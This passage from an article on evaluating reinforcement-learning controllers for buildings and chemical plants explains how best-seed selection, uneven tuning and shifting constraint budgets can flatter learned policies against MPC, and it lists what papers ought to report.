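Reporting only the best seed would also have changed the comparison with MPC. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of five SAC-Lagrangian policies would be expected to have a discomfort of about 3.6 kelvin-hours, compared with 4.3 for strict MPC. Learned control could then have appeared more comfortable than MPC, although the average learned policy is clearly worse.

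The tuning in their study was also unusually careful. The researchers ran 128 search trials for every learner, made all decisions on one set of test periods, and reported results from another. But the search criterion differed between learners. For weighted SAC, they sought the lowest sum of energy and weighted discomfort. For SAC-Lagrangian, they sought the lowest energy among settings at least as comfortable as the PI controller, which is a very loose standard. With a fixed weight of 100, equal to the multiplier's cap, SAC had half the discomfort of SAC-Lagrangian and used 10% more energy. Part of this difference may come from the search criterion rather than the multiplier.

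Most studies are less careful. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. The runs used to choose a weight make the resulting policy look better than it is, even though trial and error is a sensible way to find a good weight. For example, if a researcher trains twelve policies that each break the limit in 5% of runs, and tests each one in 20 runs, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will show no violations.

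Changing the limit after seeing the results has a similar effect. A policy with an average violation total of 27 fails at a budget of 25 and passes at 30, so readers need to know which budget was set first. The researchers in the Trane trials reported that they had relaxed some limits partway through, so readers can take this into account.

Selecting the best of several trained policies is usually defended on the grounds that an owner would install only that one. This is right as long as new runs confirm the choice, but the result then describes the whole procedure, so the computing time should include the policies that were not chosen. A fair comparison also puts similar effort into the rival method, and unequal effort can favour either side. The PC-Gym learners were not tuned, while in the lutein study the MPC baseline often found no action that satisfied its limits.

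### What a paper needs to report

| Information | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Return before penalties, and violations, for the learned policy, the old controller and an MPC tuned to the same limits | Whether the policy beats good control or only poor control |
| The model, measurements and forecasts available to each controller | Whether better information explains the difference |
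| Results at two or more budgets or back-offs | How much reward the last violations are worth |
| Hours observed, violating steps, violating runs and the largest excursion | The upper bound on the violation rate, and how serious the breaches were |
| Every intervention by a filter, trip or operator | Whether the policy relies on other layers to stay safe |
| All seeds, the number of tuning trials for each method and the rule for choosing the final policy | How much of the result may be luck or extra effort |
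| When the researchers fixed the limits and pass marks, and any later changes | Whether the target moved |
| The same policy's results in the simulator and on the plant | How much it lost in transfer |

Much of this already exists in training logs and plant records. The tuned MPC takes the most extra work, but besides ranking the two methods, it gives a lower bound on the best return within the limit. In the second reactor, the learned policy earns 85 units an hour and the old loops earn 80. If an MPC earned 88 within the same limit, the best return within the limit would be at least 88. A reader would then know that caution and imperfect learning together lower the policy's return by at least 3 units an hour, even without knowing the true optimum of 94.

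MPC can also help to estimate how much reward is lost to the constraint. In a simulator, a researcher can run the same well-informed MPC with and without the limit, then subtract the constrained return from the unconstrained one. The estimate depends on how accurate the simulator is above the limit, where engineers usually have the least data.
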